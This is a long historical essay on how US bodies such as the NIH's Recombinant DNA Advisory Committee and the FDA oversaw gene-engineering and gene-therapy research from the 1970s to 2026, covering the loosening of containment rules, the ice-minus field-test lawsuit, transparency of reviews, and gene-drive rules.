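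The RAC voted 12 to 0, with one abstention, in favor of the trial. The final recommendation left out the proposal to keep Penn from recruiting patients, according to Nature News' *First CRISPR clinical trial gets green light from US panel* (2016). The committee asked Penn only to find ways to "mitigate" its conflicts of interest. June said the university was already taking steps, such as keeping him out of patient selection.

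Stadtmauer and colleagues later wrote that the RAC had "reviewed and approved" their protocol, but the vote was only advisory. The members' greatest concern was Penn's role in treating patients, and some had wanted to exclude it from that role. Penn apparently treated all of the trial's patients, since the registry entry reproduced by CRISPR Medicine News lists it as the only location.

Stadtmauer and colleagues infused only three patients with the edited cells, in 2019, and reported no serious adverse events from the infusions. They found a few cuts at unintended places in the DNA and some cells with rearranged chromosomes, though these cells became less common over time. Penn then ended the trial to pursue other targets. Three patients are too few to show that the treatment was safe, let alone that the RAC's questions made it safer. The review's clearest effect was to put Penn's conflict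 of interest in the news more than two years before anyone received the cells.

### How the FDA reviews in private

After the RAC reviewed the Penn protocol, it went to the FDA, where the public could no longer follow it. A sponsor that wants to test a gene therapy in people files an investigational new drug application, and the FDA has 30 days to let the trial start or put it on hold. The agency generally does not even disclose that it is considering an application. If it approves the product for sale, it may publish its reviews with the trade secrets removed.

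The FDA publishes its reviews of a treatment after approving it, but most experimental treatments are never approved. According to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA reviewed 840 gene transfer applications between 1996 and 2013 and approved no gene transfer product for sale. Under this practice, it therefore published no reviews in those years that would have shown the public how it judged these trials.

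| Body, about 2013 | Could the public watch? | Could the public speak? | Could the public consult the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | Yes, in person or online | Yes, during public comment | Minutes, webcasts, protocols and correspondence |
| FDA | Only when it called a public advisory meeting | Only at such a meeting | Usually only after a product's approval |
| IBC | If the institution chose to allow it | If the institution chose to allow it | Minutes on request |
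| IRB | Generally no | Generally no | Generally no |

The FDA has good reasons for some of this privacy. It examines details that a competitor could copy, including how a company makes its product, how pure the product is and how long it keeps. It also meets sponsors before they apply, when plans are unfinished and candor is useful. But these reasons do not apply equally to everything the FDA sees. A competitor would gain little from learning that a consent form was misleading, or that a university had not explained how it would manage a conflict of interest.

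### GeMCRIS, the public trial database

In 2004 the NIH and the FDA opened the Genetic Modification Clinical Research Information System (GeMCRIS), partly because many investigators had been reporting patients' adverse events to the FDA but not to the NIH. Investigators could now report to the agencies through a secure part of the system. The public part let anyone look up a trial and see which disease it addressed, who was running it and where, which gene and vector the researchers used, and how they delivered them. It also contained information on adverse events and links to material from RAC reviews. By the summer of 2013 it covered more than 1,000 protocols.

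This let people answer questions they could not have answered from any single set of minutes. A researcher planning a trial with a particular virus, or a patient invited to join one, could find earlier trials that had used that virus and see what had gone wrong.

The NIH stopped updating GeMCRIS in August 2018 and planned to take it offline by the fall of 2019, the journalist Melinda Young reported that year. The agency had also stopped registering new gene transfer trials, so it would have had little to add. Researchers could still use ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's general registry, but Donald Kohn, a gene therapy researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Young that it held less information. Kohn supported ending the RAC's review of every protocol, but he still wanted a complete count of the patients who had received each kind of gene therapy, so that regulators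 and watchdog groups would know how many people a newly discovered danger might affect.

Daniel Kavanagh, who advised a company that runs review boards, thought only a few specialists had found the database useful, and said they would all have downloaded it before it closed. Those downloads do not help a patient or a journalist who first needs the information years later, and a private copy from 2019 contains no later trials.

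Other parts of the record are better preserved. A web archive at the University of North Texas holds many of the RAC's minutes, along with NIH's *Human Gene Transfer Protocols* (2012), a list that begins with the gene-marking study of 1988.

### What openness gained and what it cost

The best evidence that the RAC helped researchers share safety lessons comes from its work between public reviews. A group of its clinical members met every quarter to examine serious adverse events that might be related to gene transfer, along with summaries of more than 400 amendments and annual reports. They looked for patterns across trials and reported them to the full committee. The FDA could look for the same patterns, but its confidentiality rules limited what it could tell other researchers. Investigators also described their own problems at RAC meetings. At the meeting that reviewed the CRISPR trial,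 June was scheduled to report on a rare event in the manufacture of another kind of engineered T cell. Nobody has counted the injuries that such warnings prevented, and the adverse event tables published with the minutes varied in how clearly they showed whether gene transfer was the cause.

The evidence on trust is thinner. The Institute of Medicine lists building public trust as one of the purposes of open review, but that does not show that open review achieved it. A reader who learned about the CRISPR trial from coverage of the meeting might well have trusted Penn less. That would not count against openness, because Penn had not yet explained how it would handle the conflict, and people should be able to withhold their trust for such a reason. Reporters also made mistakes. Begley wrote that the cells carried a chimeric antigen receptor, a different kind of engineered receptor, although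 June told the committee that they did not. Still, the meeting gave reporters far more information than Penn would have. *Human CRISPR study clears NIH committee hurdle* (BioCentury, 2016) reports that the university declined to provide further details of the protocol.

Delay was a drawback of public review, but its length varied. Judging by its number, 1604-1524, the NIH probably registered the CRISPR protocol in April 2016, about two months before the RAC voted on it. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says that the whole approval process, including the FDA and the local committees, took more than two years. Most of that time came after the public review ended.

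The RAC's approval of the 1988 gene-marking study came late, partly because of Rifkin's lawsuit and the demand for a unanimous vote. According to the Institute of Medicine, another reason was that the investigators were reluctant to give the committee the safety data it had asked for, because they feared for their chances of publication. Journals often refuse findings that have already appeared elsewhere, so a researcher who answers a safety question with data in public may be unable to publish them later. The RAC eventually got the data, but the case shows how an open meeting can make researchers less forthcoming than a closed one.

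Evidence that open review of clinical trials exposed valuable trade secrets is harder to find. Sponsors rarely avoided the RAC, but most had little choice because they needed hospitals that took NIH money, so their participation is only weak evidence that they had little fear of exposure. Researchers could also keep some information private. June declined to give Nature News the details of his financial interests, and the RAC could not compel him to disclose them.

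The burdens of public review seem modest for trials like Penn's, in which the method was new and the public had reason to care about the answers, but they would have been harder to justify for a vector already tested in many trials.

### Minutes from the local committees

Since the RAC's reviews ended, the local committees have become the main source of public records about the oversight of individual trials. Institutions already had to provide IBC minutes on request, and the Guidelines encouraged them to open the meetings when they could. In 2025 the NIH began requiring institutions to post the approved minutes of every IBC meeting held on or after June 1, 2025, according to the CITI Program, which trains research staff. Institutions may first remove private or proprietary information. The NIH also began to publish the names and roles of each committee's members.

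Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Minutes for Biosafety Committee* (2025) record the New York cancer center's June 2025 review of a first-in-human trial. The trial combined engineered T cells with an mRNA treatment for patients with melanoma or synovial sarcoma, both of which were also on Penn's list in 2016. The minutes name the investigator, briefly describe the trial and state that the committee approved it without requiring changes. The center prepared the minutes on August 11, well after the decision.

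Readers of these minutes can learn that the trial exists and that a committee considered its biological hazards. They will not find a debate about conflicts of interest or the consent form, because IBCs no longer assess the risks to participants, and the IRBs that do have no similar duty to post their minutes. If the NIH adopts its 2026 draft policy, fewer clinical trials will need IBC approval, and fewer will appear in IBC minutes.

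## Loosening the rules as evidence came in

The NIH has been removing experiments from its Guidelines since 1978, and its draft policy of 2026 would remove more. Berg and colleagues proposed something like this in 1975, with strict standards that scientists would revise as evidence came in. The approach suits a danger that nobody can yet measure, because a regulator can drop an unnecessary precaution later but cannot recall an organism that has escaped and multiplied. It works only if someone does the research that could justify a change and the people who judge it would accept an unwelcome result.

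### Who had to prove what

Under the procedure of December 1978, the NIH director decided on each proposed change after public comment and a RAC vote, and he published his reasons. Each action had to present "no significant risk to health or the environment", a standard that the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit quoted in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985).

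This standard put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted looser rules. A scientist who asked to move an experiment from a P3 laboratory to the less secure P2 had to persuade the RAC that P2 was safe enough. If the evidence was unclear, the experiment stayed at P3.

James Watson, the director of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in its annual report, CSHL (1976), that scientists had been wrong to start by assuming danger. He said that since nobody could effectively regulate work with bacteria and viruses already known to cause disease, nobody could write logical rules for dangers that were even harder to measure. It was inconsistent to regulate uncertain dangers more strictly than known ones, but the NIH could also have fixed this by tightening the rules for known pathogens, as its 2026 draft would do.

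Exempting a class of experiments from the NIH rules was a bigger step than lowering its containment level because it reversed the burden of proof. Researchers no longer had to justify the exempted experiments, and critics who wanted them back under the rules would need evidence of harm.

### The Falmouth meeting of 1977

In June 1977 about 50 scientists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of *E. coli* K-12. Many were specialists in infectious disease or gut bacteria, and Fredrickson later said the 1976 Guidelines had been written without such experts. Sherwood Gorbach, a physician at Tufts University, chaired the meeting and reported the results to Fredrickson in a letter dated July 14.

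The participants considered whether K-12 could settle in the human gut and whether foreign DNA could make it cause an epidemic. Researchers had already fed billions of K-12 bacteria to volunteers, who typically stopped excreting them within a week. The strain had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and had lost parts of its outer surface that help wild *E. coli* survive in the intestine. Other researchers had tried and failed to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from bacteria that do. To start an epidemic, a bacterium has to attach itself to its host, resist the host's defenses, multiply and reach new hosts, which takes many genes working together. The participants agreed that inserted DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

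According to Grace, the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis argued more generally that natural selection should put new recombinant organisms at a disadvantage outside the laboratory, so they would not endanger the public. Microbiologists' experience supported him, since the mutants they worked with were usually feeble. This was a reason to expect most recombinants to die out, but it could not rule out an exception, especially if someone designed an organism to thrive outdoors.

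Participants at Falmouth agreed less about whether K-12 might pass a plasmid to wild bacteria in the gut than about the risk of epidemics. A laboratory worker might also fall ill without infecting anyone else, for example if bacteria in the gut briefly produced a hormone or toxin. Most of the data came from ordinary K-12, because researchers had done few tests with recombinant strains.

Some later results were less reassuring. Stuart Levy, also at Tufts, found that the weakened strains survived in people in greater numbers than their designers had predicted. By the end of 1979, he had not tested whether the strains could pass plasmids to anaerobes, the oxygen-avoiding species that make up most of the bacteria in the gut. None of this contradicted the conclusion about epidemics, but it weakened the case for relying on biological containment alone.

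### Polyoma virus in mice

Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, virologists at the NIH, and their colleagues tested the original fear more directly. They used polyoma, a mouse virus that resembles SV40 and can cause tumors in newborn rodents. The test was sensitive because a tiny dose of polyoma infects mice, and antibodies in their blood later reveal the infection.

The researchers inserted the complete DNA of the virus into a plasmid and put the plasmid into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. They also injected purified recombinant DNA alone. For comparison, they gave other mice the virus itself or its ordinary DNA. Some weeks later, they tested the animals' blood.

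The results appeared in 1979. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected no mice, either by mouth or by injection. The purified plasmid containing the viral DNA did not infect them either, but the viral DNA became infectious once the researchers cut it out with an enzyme. Molecules containing two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end could also infect mice after injection, probably because a mouse cell could recombine the copies and release a complete virus genome. These molecules were still far less infectious than the virus.

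In 1971, Robert Pollack had warned that bacteria in the gut might deliver a tumor virus to the body's cells. The experiments gave strong evidence against that danger for this virus. Laboratory workers were much safer handling the cloned DNA in weakened bacteria than handling the virus itself, yet the rules for the virus were lighter.

The critics Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon gave a less reassuring interpretation of the experiments in *Nature* that December. Recombinant molecules had infected animals under some conditions, and the two thought other risks remained untested. They had a point, although the infections followed injections of purified material, and a laboratory accident would not normally expose anyone that way.

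A test for infection could also miss a risk of cancer, because part of a viral genome may be able to make a cell cancerous even if it cannot produce new virus. *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments* reports that plasmids with a little over half of the polyoma genome efficiently transformed rat cells in culture, meaning that the cells began to grow like tumor cells. This experiment too used purified DNA, so it did not show that bacteria could deliver it. No experiment with a virus could settle whether bacteria might harm people by making a toxin, because a toxin can act without any DNA entering a human cell.

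### The revisions of 1978 to 1983

The NIH made its first large relaxation in December 1978. According to the National Library of Medicine's note on *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*, the containment requirements for the K-12 strain were "greatly eased" because of a growing belief that foreign DNA in the strain did not pose the environmental hazards scientists had feared. The NIH also exempted some experiments entirely, such as those that joined DNA from species known to exchange it in nature. At the same time, it extended the Guidelines to privately funded experiments at the institutions it supported.

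Fredrickson eased the rules for viruses without waiting for the polyoma results. In January 1978, the NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization had held a workshop in Ascot, England, where virologists judged that viral DNA in K-12 was generally less dangerous than the virus it came from. Martin and Rowe published the experimental results supporting this judgment after the revised Guidelines came out.

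| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Containment for K-12 falls sharply; some experiments become exempt; the director may make exceptions to the bans |
| January 1980 | Physical containment falls again for many K-12 experiments |
| November 1980 | Institutions no longer file memoranda with the NIH for the riskiest experiments |
| April 1982 | Compliance stays mandatory for funded institutions; experiments once banned may proceed after review |
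| June 1983 | Some field tests of plants get a different review procedure |

In September 1979 the RAC voted to exempt most K-12 experiments and to drop even the requirement to register them with a local committee. One member, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, wrote to Fredrickson on December 29 asking him to reconsider. He cited Levy's results, the criticism of the polyoma experiments, and studies in which *E. coli* had survived better than expected in sewage plants, in the air and on laboratory benches. He also predicted that the exemption would create pressure for others with riskier organisms.

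Fredrickson took a middle course. In January 1980 he moved many K-12 experiments to P1 but still required researchers to register them locally. The Congressional Research Service describes this as lower containment for some K-12 experiments but not all. It estimates that about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies used the strain, so the change could have affected at most that share. An exemption for K-12 work came soon afterward, and the Guidelines of April 1982 did not cover most of it.

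By then the RAC had considered going much further. In March 1981 the NIH published a proposal by David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, two biologists on the committee, to make the Guidelines a voluntary code of practice and lower containment for certain experiments. Berg, who had changed his mind about the risks by 1977, supported the plan. In January 1982 he told the NIH that the Guidelines were dispensable. He argued that six years of experience had made the feared dangers look remote or perhaps nonexistent, so maintaining elaborate procedures against them wasted effort and money.

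The RAC rejected the voluntary code in February 1982. It simplified the rules and lowered containment requirements but kept compliance as a condition of NIH funding. Berg's argument for a voluntary code was strongest for work with *E. coli* K-12, which the committee was already exempting, and weaker for the remaining experiments, such as those with toxin genes or dangerous pathogens, because researchers had far less experience with them. Towns such as Cambridge had written the Guidelines into local law and might have replaced a voluntary code with stricter rules of their own.

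Laboratory work had become routine, but the committee still insisted on reviewing two kinds of experiment itself. *Watch on human experiments* (1984), a news item in *Nature*, reports that members voted overwhelmingly to require full RAC review of any transfer of recombinant DNA into people, and reaffirmed their intention to review releases into the environment.

The exemptions are still in place. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists cloning in baker's yeast and the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* as exempt, along with cloning in *E. coli* K-12 unless the DNA comes from the two most dangerous groups of pathogens. SV40 is in neither group, so an experiment like the one Janet Mertz planned in 1971, which would have required a P4 laboratory in January 1977, could probably now be done on a small scale without review under the Guidelines.

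### Did evidence or pressure loosen the rules?

In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, attributes the relaxation of the NIH's rules to the power of interested groups, including governments, corporations, genetic engineering firms and scientists. She rejects the idea that the NIH relaxed its rules because scientists had resolved the technical questions. Her earlier book, *Molecular Politics* (1994), discusses the Falmouth meeting under the heading "the politics of risk assessment" and calls the later revisions a dismantling of controls.

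She argues in part that substantial uncertainty persisted throughout, so no particular policy followed from the science. The NIH's later decisions went beyond the question that scientists had answered at Falmouth, which supports her argument. The participants agreed that K-12 would not cause an epidemic, but they had not settled what might happen if plasmids reached wild bacteria. Berg was soon citing their agreement as a reason to think the whole hazard had been exaggerated.

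Wright also compares the United States with Britain, where the equivalent committee included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. British and American policies differed between 1976 and 1978, although scientists in both countries could read the same studies. After 1978, as both governments worried about international competition, the policies converged. The early difference suggests that committee membership affected the rules independently of the evidence, but the unions may have brought in evidence about workplace hazards that the American committee had neglected.

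There is also direct evidence of pressure. The Harvard microbiologist complained that scientists at the University of Wisconsin had organized a letter-writing campaign for the exemption, and that RAC members under pressure were accepting hearsay as fact. He said that in December 1979 the RAC considered a plan by Genentech and the federal laboratory on Plum Island, New York, to clone parts of the foot-and-mouth disease virus. Members heard that the last American outbreak had been in 1929. Sheldon Krimsky, the philosopher who had sat on the Cambridge board, told them only after they had voted that there had been an outbreak close to Plum Island the previous year. The visiting experts had not mentioned it. This is one opponent's account, but it describes a specific case in which the committee voted without relevant evidence.

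The NIH was also judging evidence it had paid for. Its risk assessment program included the polyoma experiments, while its main business was funding the research that the rules restricted. This does not discredit Martin and Rowe, who reported the results that critics later used against them, but the agency had some control over which risks researchers studied.

The National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* gives the conventional account, which is that many of the feared risks turned out to be "greatly overestimated or simply nonexistent" as laboratory experience accumulated, and that the NIH relaxed its standards in 1978 as a result. By that year American researchers had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA, apparently without making anyone ill. But a clean record under strict containment is weak evidence of safety under light containment. The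 record since then is much stronger evidence, because biologists have cloned DNA in *E. coli* K-12 on an enormous scale for more than 40 years under ordinary laboratory conditions.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Give Genetic Engineering Some Breathing Room* cites a 1982 analysis by the World Health Organization's European office, which found that existing methods could assess and manage the risks, and a 1987 National Academy of Sciences white paper, which found no evidence of hazards unique to the technique. Wright could answer that scientists with a stake in the technology dominated such bodies and, more persuasively, that evidence from 1982 or 1987 cannot explain a decision made in 1978, even if it shows the decision was right.

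The pattern of the revisions is a better reply to her, because pressure alone would not easily explain why they were so selective. Commercial hopes predated 1978. Yi describes how Morrow's frog experiment alarmed scientists and attracted entrepreneurs at the same time, so companies and universities already had a motive to resist in 1976, when the NIH wrote its strictest rules. The committee then relaxed the rules fastest for K-12, where it had the most data, and kept its review of releases and human experiments, where it had little. It also rejected the voluntary code, although some of the most eminent biologists in the country wanted it.

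The evidence gave the RAC good grounds for loosening the rules, but pressure from impatient scientists probably led it to act sooner than a neutral body would have. The committee voted for the K-12 exemption before Levy had finished his work on plasmid transfer. It did not have to hurry, since another year of registering experiments would have been a small burden on researchers. The committee was fortunate that nothing serious emerged from the unfinished studies.

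### The ice-minus bacteria

The reassuring evidence that K-12 survived poorly outside a laboratory was of little use once scientists wanted to release engineered organisms outdoors, because a bacterium meant to protect crops has to survive in a field.

In September 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, asked the NIH for permission to spray altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein that ice crystals form around, so plants that carry them suffer frost damage at temperatures they could otherwise withstand. The researchers had deleted the gene for this protein. They hoped their "ice-minus" bacteria would displace the natural ones and protect the crops.

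The 1976 Guidelines had banned all such releases. Since December 1978 the director had been able to make exceptions on the RAC's advice, and he had promised to ask the committee for clearer standards, but they had not appeared by the time the case reached the appeals court. He had approved field tests of corn at Stanford in 1981 and of tomato and tobacco plants at Cornell in April 1983, but the researchers never carried out the tests.

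The NIH announced the Berkeley proposal in the Federal Register and received no comments. On October 25, 1982, RAC members raised questions about the number of test sites, missing information and possible effects on rainfall, but they recommended approval by 7 votes to 5, with two abstentions. The director, James Wyngaarden, asked for further consideration, and the researchers revised the proposal to use one site instead of six. On April 11, 1983, the committee voted 19 to 0 in favor, and Wyngaarden approved the test on June 1.

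That September, Jeremy Rifkin, another individual and three environmental groups, including Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends, sued. Nine scientists, including the ecologist Eugene Odum, signed statements in support, according to *Les risques associés au largage dans l’environnement d’organismes génétiquement modifiés* (Limoges, Anderson and colleagues, 1993). The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. An agency must write a full environmental impact statement if the effects may be significant. Otherwise it normally has to publish a shorter environmental assessment explaining why they are not.

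A district court blocked the Berkeley test on May 18, 1984, about a week before it was due to start, and barred the NIH from approving other releases. In 1985 the appeals court upheld the order against the test. The judges found that the NIH had not seriously considered what would happen if the bacteria spread beyond the field, although it had identified dispersal as a hazard in its impact statement on the 1976 Guidelines. They did not find that the bacteria were dangerous.

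The RAC's minutes contained one sentence on the subject. A reviewer had noted that insects or wind might carry some bacteria to nearby sites, but that there would be few living cells and natural processes would limit their survival. He had taken this almost word for word from the researchers' proposal, and no one had considered what the surviving cells might do.

The university's best scientific argument was that bacteria without the ice protein already existed in nature and that chemically produced mutants had done no harm. But in their proposal, Lindow and Panopoulos had justified the experiment by describing the engineered bacteria as more stable and better able to compete than the chemical mutants, which weakened the university's comparison.

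Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but defended the scientists. He could understand the unanimous vote, because the organisms were substantially the same as some already living in the area. He wrote that the reviewers had considered many environmental issues, but that the proof of this was scattered through the record. He blamed the Foundation for not objecting when the NIH invited comments, and warned that such lawsuits could cripple genetic engineering by delaying it. His colleagues replied in effect that publishing a notice did not relieve the NIH of its duty to consider an obvious hazard.

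The appeals court lifted the ban on other approvals because the NIH might still assess each release properly. It also declined to require an impact statement for the whole program, but told the NIH to consider whether one was needed.

The case exposed a weakness in the RAC that had not shown in its work with K-12. Most of its scientists knew about molecules, microbes or medicine, and a House subcommittee concluded in February 1984 that the committee had limited expertise for judging environmental hazards. The 19 to 0 vote was therefore less reassuring than it looked. The questions in October 1982 were good, and five members voted no, but reducing the sites to one did not resolve what would happen if the bacteria spread from it.

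The district court's order also created an odd difference between universities and companies, because it did not cover companies. Advanced Genetic Sciences, which was helping to pay for the Berkeley research, had voluntarily submitted its own plan to spray ice-minus bacteria on strawberries. Two weeks after the order, the RAC recommended the company's test, which used the same bacterium as the Berkeley test and similar monitoring. This time the committee carefully explained why it expected no serious harm. Limoges and colleagues report that the NIH's leaders had still not acted on the recommendation at the end of 1984.

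By then the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had claimed authority over such tests under the laws on pesticides and toxic substances. The company withdrew its proposal from the NIH and took it to the EPA, which issued a permit in November 1985. The Foundation sued again and lost when a federal court held that the permit complied with the pesticide law (ELR, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, 1986). Residents of Monterey County, California, where the company planned the test, had learned of it only in December 1985, from the news media, and protested so strongly that the company offered to move it. Both groups finally sprayed their bacteria in April 1987, at other sites in California, and nobody reported environmental damage.

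In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that only small, realistic field tests could answer certain questions about releasing engineered organisms, and that such tests were unlikely to cause environmental problems. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, was more cautious that year. It rated the probability of ecological disruption as low but the possible damage as extremely severe, and it wanted agencies to end some exemptions because the science behind them was incomplete. By 1989 federal agencies had permitted more than 50 releases, according to the National Academies. The agencies had chosen tests that seemed low in risk, so the results were better evidence for allowing further small trials than for allowing releases in general.

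### The 2024 rules on gene drives

When the NIH proposed to abolish the RAC in 1996, it said it had steadily given up oversight of each part of the field as that part matured, according to the Institute of Medicine. The NIH has also added requirements when scientists developed a technique with unfamiliar risks. Gene drives are the clearest recent example. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that proportion, so the gene can spread through a wild population over several generations even if it does not help the animals that carry it. Bernard Davis's argument that natural selection would remove escaped recombinants is therefore much less reassuring for gene drives.

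The NIH proposed the new rules in August 2023, following recommendations from NExTRAC, the RAC's successor. It received 28 comments, most of which raised no general objection, and the rules took effect on September 30, 2024. The Federal Register's *Final Action Under the NIH Guidelines* (2024) sets a minimum of biosafety level 2, the modern counterpart of P2, for research with organisms that carry gene drives. An institution must appoint a biological safety officer for this work, and its IBC must have access to someone who understands ecological effects, who can be an outside consultant. This requirement addresses, at the local level, the lack of ecological expertise that the ice-minus case exposed.

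The rules apply only in laboratories. The NIH does not currently support field releases of these organisms, so it did not have to decide how anyone should review one. In the same notice, it moved West Nile virus and St. Louis encephalitis virus into a lower risk group to match other federal safety guidance.

For gene drives, the NIH returned to the 1975 approach. It advised institutions to consider stricter containment until they had safety data to support lowering it. Some commenters had already asked how to apply for a lower containment level, and the NIH replied that it would consider requests case by case.

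## Human gene therapy and the loss of the power to approve

While the NIH was freeing most work with *E. coli* K-12 from its Guidelines, the RAC took up experiments that put genes into people. At first it examined every one and sent its recommendations to the NIH director, who could stop a study by refusing to approve it. In 1997 the RAC lost its part in approval and became only an adviser. It could still criticize a study, but the criticism had no effect unless someone with more power acted on it. In 2016 its members also lost their say in which protocols they discussed.

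| Period | Protocols the RAC reviewed | Who chose them | Effect of the RAC's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 to 1995 | Almost all those from institutions with NIH funding | No choice was necessary | The NIH director approved or refused on its recommendation |
| 1995 to 1997 | Novel ones | The RAC and the FDA together | As before |
| 1997 to 2016 | Those with new or troubling features | Mainly the RAC's members | Advice to investigators, the FDA and local committees |
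| 2016 to 2019 | Those that met set criteria | A local committee with the NIH's agreement, or the NIH director | Advice, as before |

### *Splicing Life*

In the summer of 1980, the heads of Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organizations wrote to President Jimmy Carter about genetic engineering. According to Cook-Deegan, they warned of "a new era of fundamental danger" and complained that no government body was dealing with the ethical questions. Within weeks Martin Cline was treating his patients in Israel and Italy. The letter went to a new presidential commission on medical ethics, whose executive director was Alexander Capron, the lawyer who had spoken at Asilomar.

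The President's Commission's *Splicing Life* (1982) accepted the complaint about oversight. In 1980 no single agency had been responsible for studying the field, and the interagency body that was supposed to coordinate it was giving no leadership. But the commissioners thought that fears of remaking human beings were exaggerated. The treatments doctors were planning would alter only somatic cells, meaning cells other than those that produce eggs and sperm. The patient's children would not inherit the change, so the commissioners thought the ordinary ethical standards for a new therapy were enough. They wanted much closer scrutiny of changes that would be inherited, and of attempts to improve healthy people. They doubted that anyone could draw a firm line between treatment and enhancement, and worried that doctors might gradually move from one to the other.

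The RAC had spent its first years on the risk of laboratory accidents, and the commissioners said it should now also consider how people intended to use the technique. They wanted a "next generation" RAC that geneticists would not dominate and that would be independent of the NIH, the main federal sponsor of the research.

Their reasons concerned the limits of expertise. A geneticist might estimate that a procedure has a 5 percent chance of causing some harm, but that estimate does not determine whether the risk is acceptable or who should bear it. The commissioners suggested that the public can reasonably rely on experts who largely agree, owe their standing to their qualifications rather than politics, and have no serious conflict of interest. A committee inside the agency that paid for the research would always have some trouble meeting the last condition.

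The NIH extended the RAC's oversight to human gene therapy and kept the committee within the agency. Under a plan published in January 1984, a new group would examine each protocol, the full RAC would review the group's conclusions, and the NIH director would decide. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* compares this arrangement to a national institutional review board for the first stage of the research, and credits it with forestalling a new regulatory agency, which several leaders in Congress wanted. As in 1977, scientists and officials accepted the RAC partly because the likely alternative was legislation.

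### The Points to Consider

The working group first met in public on October 12, 1984, with a 13-page draft of questions for investigators. It had good reason to hurry, because Cline had already gone ahead without permission and several laboratories were preparing for human trials. By the second meeting, in November, the group had cut the draft to 11 pages and added "somatic cell" to the title. Fifty-one religious leaders and theologians had signed a letter in 1983 against engineering the human germline, and the group used the new title to make clear that it was not inviting germline proposals.

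The NIH received only 15 comments on the draft, mostly about minor technical matters. The RAC approved the text in May 1985. The finished "Points to Consider" contained more than 100 questions in seven areas. The Institute of Medicine notes that the document was in place well before anyone submitted a protocol.

Investigators had to defend the science and explain how they would treat the people in the trial. The RAC wanted to know, for instance:

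- what side effects the treatment might have, and what it would cost compared with the alternatives, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter that described the October 1984 draft;
- whether the laboratory and animal tests had used suitable models and produced enough data on safety;
- how the investigators would follow participants over the long term, which mattered because an inserted gene might persist for life;
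- whether they would ask for permission to perform an autopsy if a participant died;
- how they would protect participants' privacy and handle interest from the press.

The questions on autopsies and the press appear in the contents of a later version, NIH's *Points to Consider in the Design and Submission of Protocols*. Few of these matters are unique to gene therapy, but a patient in one of the first trials was far more likely than most research participants to be approached by reporters. The question about cost fell outside the FDA's job of judging whether a product is safe and effective.

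Writing the questions early let the working group argue about standards before any particular patient was waiting and before any investigator had years of work at stake. But the document set no thresholds for the answers. Investigators had to report their animal data, for example, but the document did not specify how good the data had to be. The RAC would have to decide that case by case, and its members did not always agree.

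### The first approvals, 1988 to 1990

The first protocol was a gene-marking study in cancer patients. The investigators would add a gene to immune cells so that they could trace the cells after returning them to the patient. The gene itself was not meant to treat anything.

Sources disagree about the date, mostly because they count different events. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, the investigator's memoir, dates the RAC's final vote to December 9, 1988, and the first patient's treatment to May 22, 1989. Finch and Gostin date the RAC's first protocol review to 1989, which is too late because the committee had already split over this protocol in October 1988.

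The first approved attempt to treat a disease followed in 1990, in a child with severe combined immunodeficiency, an inherited disorder that leaves the body almost unable to fight infection. The Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014) gives that year. Another passage in the same volume dates the protocol's approval to 1989, possibly through confusion with the year the gene-marking study treated its first patient.

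In the gene-marking study, the need for approval gave the investigators a reason to provide safety data. They had been slow to hand it over, but they supplied more once the NIH director refused to act on a split vote. A committee that could only advise could have asked for the same information, but the investigators would have been free to start the trial without providing it.

### Too many similar protocols

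By December 1996 the RAC had considered 149 protocols, according to Cook-Deegan. Many resembled ones it had already seen, and all of them also had to pass review by the FDA and the local committees.

The overlap with the FDA was the hardest to defend. The FDA had issued its own "Points to Consider" in 1991, and by 1993 it had reviewed hundreds of proposals for research with gene transfer or altered cells. The FDA's authority, unlike the NIH's, covered every trial in the country, whoever paid for it. Sponsors could reasonably ask why they needed approval from two federal agencies.

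The NIH tried several ways to reduce the burden of review. In 1991 it merged the gene therapy subcommittee into the full RAC, so a protocol no longer had to pass through both. In 1992 the NIH director created a "compassionate use" exemption, which allowed doctors to use gene transfer in individual patients without the regular review. The motive is understandable, since a dying patient might not survive until the next RAC meeting. But the exemption also meant that the patients least able to refuse an experimental treatment could receive one without the public scrutiny that the RAC existed to provide.

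An accelerated review procedure for some protocols followed in 1993. Under changes set out in the Federal Register (1995), the FDA would finish reviewing these protocols, and the RAC would no longer review them or minor changes to existing trials. That year, the NIH and the FDA also agreed that the FDA would take the lead on all gene therapy protocols and that the RAC would publicly review only novel ones.

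Harold Varmus, by then the NIH director, also asked an outside committee led by the biologist Inder Verma what the RAC should do in future. The committee reported in 1995 that gene transfer still differed enough from other research to deserve public scrutiny. It recommended, however, that the RAC stop reviewing every protocol and concentrate on special concerns, such as new vectors.

### The proposal to abolish the RAC

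In July 1996 Varmus proposed to abolish the RAC, which went much further than Verma's committee had advised. He argued that the RAC's review of protocols duplicated the FDA's and that national conferences could continue the public discussion.

He was right about the duplication, but conferences were a poor substitute. Speakers could discuss viral vectors in general, but they could not require the investigator in charge of an upcoming trial to answer written questions about its consent form. The FDA would also be the only federal body reviewing protocols, and it would review them in private.

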